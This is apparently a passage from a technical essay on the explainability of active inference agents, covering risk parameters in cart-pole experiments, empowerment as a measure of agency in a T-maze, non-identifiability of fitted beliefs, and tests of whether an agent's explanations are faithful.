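The usual reply is to build agents from variables that have names from the start, as AXIOM's designers did. For example, one agent in *On Predictive planning and counterfactual learning in active inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) learns which action to take in each state and keeps a running "risk" value, Γ, between 0 and 1. It updates the link between a state and an action in proportion to 1 − 2Γ. At a risk of 0.2 the factor is 0.6, which strengthens the link, and at 0.9 it is −0.8, which weakens it. The risk value therefore shows whether the agent is reinforcing or unlearning its recent behaviour.

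Paul and colleagues tested this agent on balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 100 episodes, they halved both the angle at which the pole counted as fallen and the distance the cart could travel. The risk jumped, then declined as the agent improved. They present this to illustrate how explainable active inference is. The plot shows when the agent began to unlearn its behaviour, but not what had changed in the task.

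This reply works for small models whose builders know which variables matter. Paul and colleagues' agents observe their true state directly, so nobody has to work out what a learned state means. A name can also mislead if the model is wrong, as with the toy robot that overestimated how often the box hides a block. And these models are readable more because their states are named than because the agents minimise free energy. A planner that maximised reward over the same named states would be about as easy to read, so these examples support hand-specified models in general, not active inference in particular.

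### Describing other AI systems

*Active Inference* also suggests measuring how much agency AI systems have, whether they are "active inference-based or otherwise", by adapting a method from computational psychiatry called computational phenotyping. Researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour, then look for the parameters that account for the symptoms. The same could be done with an AI system's behaviour.

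Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. In a simplified T-maze, the agent can go left, right or to the cue. Before it visits the cue, going left and going right have the same predicted outcomes, cheese or a shock with equal probability, so the agent effectively has two options and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predicted outcomes, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once the agent enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave, so every action leads to the same observation and empowerment is zero.

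The paper calls these values intermediate, high and low agency, and argues that systems with no agency should be controlled through physical constraints and those with the most through influence on their preferences. But one agent can pass through all three categories in two moves, which suggests that the measure describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent. The measure also depends on how the modeller describes the observations. In the pymdp library's version of the maze, each observation includes the agent's position, so every action has a distinct outcome and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. The researchers designed a smaller maze to avoid this. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and did not fit a model to any other AI system.

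A further problem with fitting such a model would be that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an AI system chooses between the two arms and goes left 73 per cent of the time. A softmax over scores gives this rate when left is better by 1 nat. One model that fits has a belief of 0.75 that the reward is on the left and a log preference for reward over shock of 2 nats, since (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 2 = 1. Another has a belief of 0.625 and a preference of 4 nats. Varying the size of the reward could help tell these two models apart. But a program that ignored the reward and drew random numbers would also go left 73 per cent of the time if its designer had set that rate.

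A fitted model can predict what a system will do without describing anything inside it. When psychiatrists use such a model to infer what is happening inside a patient, they assume that it plausibly represents the processes that produce the behaviour. For an AI system, researchers can test that assumption, because they can usually record and alter its internal states. Until they do, they can attribute a "belief" in the fitted model only to the model, not to the system.

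### Testing an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the action, whether or not it sounds plausible. The most direct test is to change the belief cited in the explanation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes as predicted. For example, the cue-and-gamble agent gambles on the left with probability 0.42 when it believes there is a 0.5 probability that the reward is there. If a researcher makes the agent certain that the reward is on the left by overwriting its belief, without showing it the cue, that probability of gambling on the left should rise to 0.83. Making it certain that the reward is on the right should lower the probability to 0.17. If the probability stayed at 0.42, the belief would not be driving the agent's choice.

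An agent this simple can hardly fail the test, because its program calculates the action from the belief. The test is more useful when a habitual network may be choosing the actions, when someone has named a learned state after training, or when a separate component writes the explanation. In BRAIN, a researcher could set the belief about the control signals to "High" and check whether the agent gives them more capacity. They could also test a claim that the agent was exploring by removing the information term and recalculating the choice. In the invented example above, the agent would still choose allocation A, so the claim would be false.

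Self-reports also need the opposite test, which changes the action and leaves the belief alone. A researcher could push Parr and Pezzulo's agent into the left arm while it still considered both sides equally likely, then ask it why it went there. A faithful answer would be that it had not chosen to. The agent has no phrase for this, so it would have to give its own reason for a move the researcher made.

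Comparing reports with ground truth requires two separate checks. For BRAIN, researchers could generate traffic at known levels to check whether the agent's beliefs are calibrated. They would also have to compare each written explanation with the belief the agent logged when it acted. If the agent mistakenly believed that demand was high, the explanation "I added capacity because I believed demand was high" could still accurately describe why it acted, and correcting the mistaken belief would mean improving the model. If the agent had instead logged a belief that demand was low, the fault would lie in whatever wrote the explanation.
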